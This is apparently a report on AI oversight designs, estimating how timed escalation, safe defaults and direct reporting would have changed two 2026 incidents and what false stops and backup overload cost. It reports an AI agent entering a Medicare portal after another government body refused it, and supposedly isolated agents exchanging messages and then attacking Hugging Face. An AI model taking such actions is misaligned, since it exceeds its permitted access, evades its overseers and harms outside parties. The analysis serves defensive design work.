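Suppose each party's detection rate is also the probability that it uses its strategy in time, and that the parties fail independently. D and E together provide 2-oversight but prevent harm only 37% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.9), whereas A alone provides 1-oversight and prevents harm 90% of the time. Using the theorem to cut five overseers to two could therefore preserve 2-oversight but lose most of the group's protection. It would be safer to count only parties that have shown in drills that they can recognise a problem and stop it in time.

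### Would these designs have helped in 2026?

The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents allow a rough test of safe defaults, timed escalation and direct reporting. Each estimate below changes one thing and assumes everything else would have happened as it did. The estimates for the Medicare portal use the dates Information Age took from the released emails and the date Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency.

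| Change | Likely effect | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia passes on any warning unread for 24 hours | A backup sees the email earlier | 11.5 hours |
| OpenAI also writes to the Signals Directorate | The directorate learns on 10 September, not 15 September | 5 days |
| Services Australia alerts senior officials within a day of reading the email | They learn on 12 September, not about 19 September | About 7 days |
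| OpenAI sends a first warning within 72 hours of recording the incident | The agency receives it by 15 August, not 10 September | 26 days |
| The agent leaves any website that refuses it access | The agent probably never enters the portal | The whole incident |

The 24-hour rule at the agency would have cut about half a day from the 84 days between the access and someone reading the email. A similar rule at OpenAI would have helped far more because most of the delay occurred there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company had planned to send a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

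The time limit on the agency's response should also have kept running after someone read the email. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after OpenAI had offered a briefing. A direct report to a national body might also have let that body compare four cases, since TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* names three other Australian agencies whose systems may have been affected.

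Only the safe default would have acted before the agent accessed the Medicare portal. According to Information Age, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body before it turned to the portal. A rule that made the agent stop after a refusal would have needed no human reviewer. But it would also have left some research questions unanswered, because ordinary websites often refuse automated requests. The rule would have worked only if software outside the agent could reliably recognise a refusal and enforce the stop.

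The designs would have helped less in the Hugging Face case. The alert of 27 June would not have triggered timed escalation, because on-call staff answered it. An automatic pause might not have helped either, since the same staff would probably have let the run continue. The pause would have needed a stricter condition for resuming the run, such as an explanation of why supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages.

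The restart on 7 July was a better opportunity to intervene. The evaluations had stopped two days earlier, when OpenAI took a compromised service offline. A rule that kept them stopped until somebody had explained the agents' behaviour could have prevented the attack that began on 11 July. An automatic pause on 19 July would have eliminated the delay of five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns, but by then the attack on Hugging Face was over.

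With direct reporting, OpenAI's incident leaders could have learned of the late May observations about 40 days before the response on 5 July. This might have prevented the attack, but only if they had understood the message board's importance. Hugging Face could not report directly to the developer because it didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

### False stops and overloaded backups

Each design makes somebody do more work or wait longer. A safe default is worth using only if it prevents enough harm. Suppose stopping a harmless action costs $200 and allowing a harmful one costs $20,000. If an agent takes 1,000 harmless actions a day and the monitor wrongly stops 1% of them, the false stops cost $2,000 a day, so the monitor has to prevent at least one harmful action every ten days to pay for itself. Mengesha notes that false alarms also damage credibility and create pressure to relax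 standards. Reviewers who have approved hundreds of harmless actions may start approving everything.

Some requirements are much harder for small deployers to meet. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time employees once holidays and illness are included. A developer can spread that cost across thousands of customers, but a retailer with ten employees can't. The retailer could run its agent only during working hours, or pay a marketplace to provide cover at night.

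The developer may then become the backup for everyone. Suppose 1,000 deployers each receive two warnings a day and fail to answer 20% of them. That sends 400 warnings a day to the developer. If each takes half an hour, handling them takes 200 hours a day, or 25 people working eight-hour shifts.

If the developer has only ten people, they can handle 160 warnings a day, and the backlog grows by 240 a day. After a week, 1,680 warnings are waiting, and a new one waits ten and a half days. The shop whose website is overloaded would be better off if the retailer's own staff checked their messages once a week.

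Knowing that there is a backup may also make deployers less careful. If they leave 40% of warnings unanswered, the developer's load doubles to 800 a day. Ten people could keep up only if deployers left no more than 8% unanswered. Even then, they would have no spare capacity for a surge, such as when a faulty update causes the same problem at hundreds of deployers in one morning. Grouping warnings with the same cause would help, because the developer could handle them together.

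The developer can prevent an unlimited backlog by pausing an agent whenever a serious warning about it has waited too long. This shifts the burden of an unanswered warning back to the deployer, which loses the use of its agent and so has a reason to answer the next one. The developer should exempt agents that are dangerous to stop, and keep some of its staff free to handle them.
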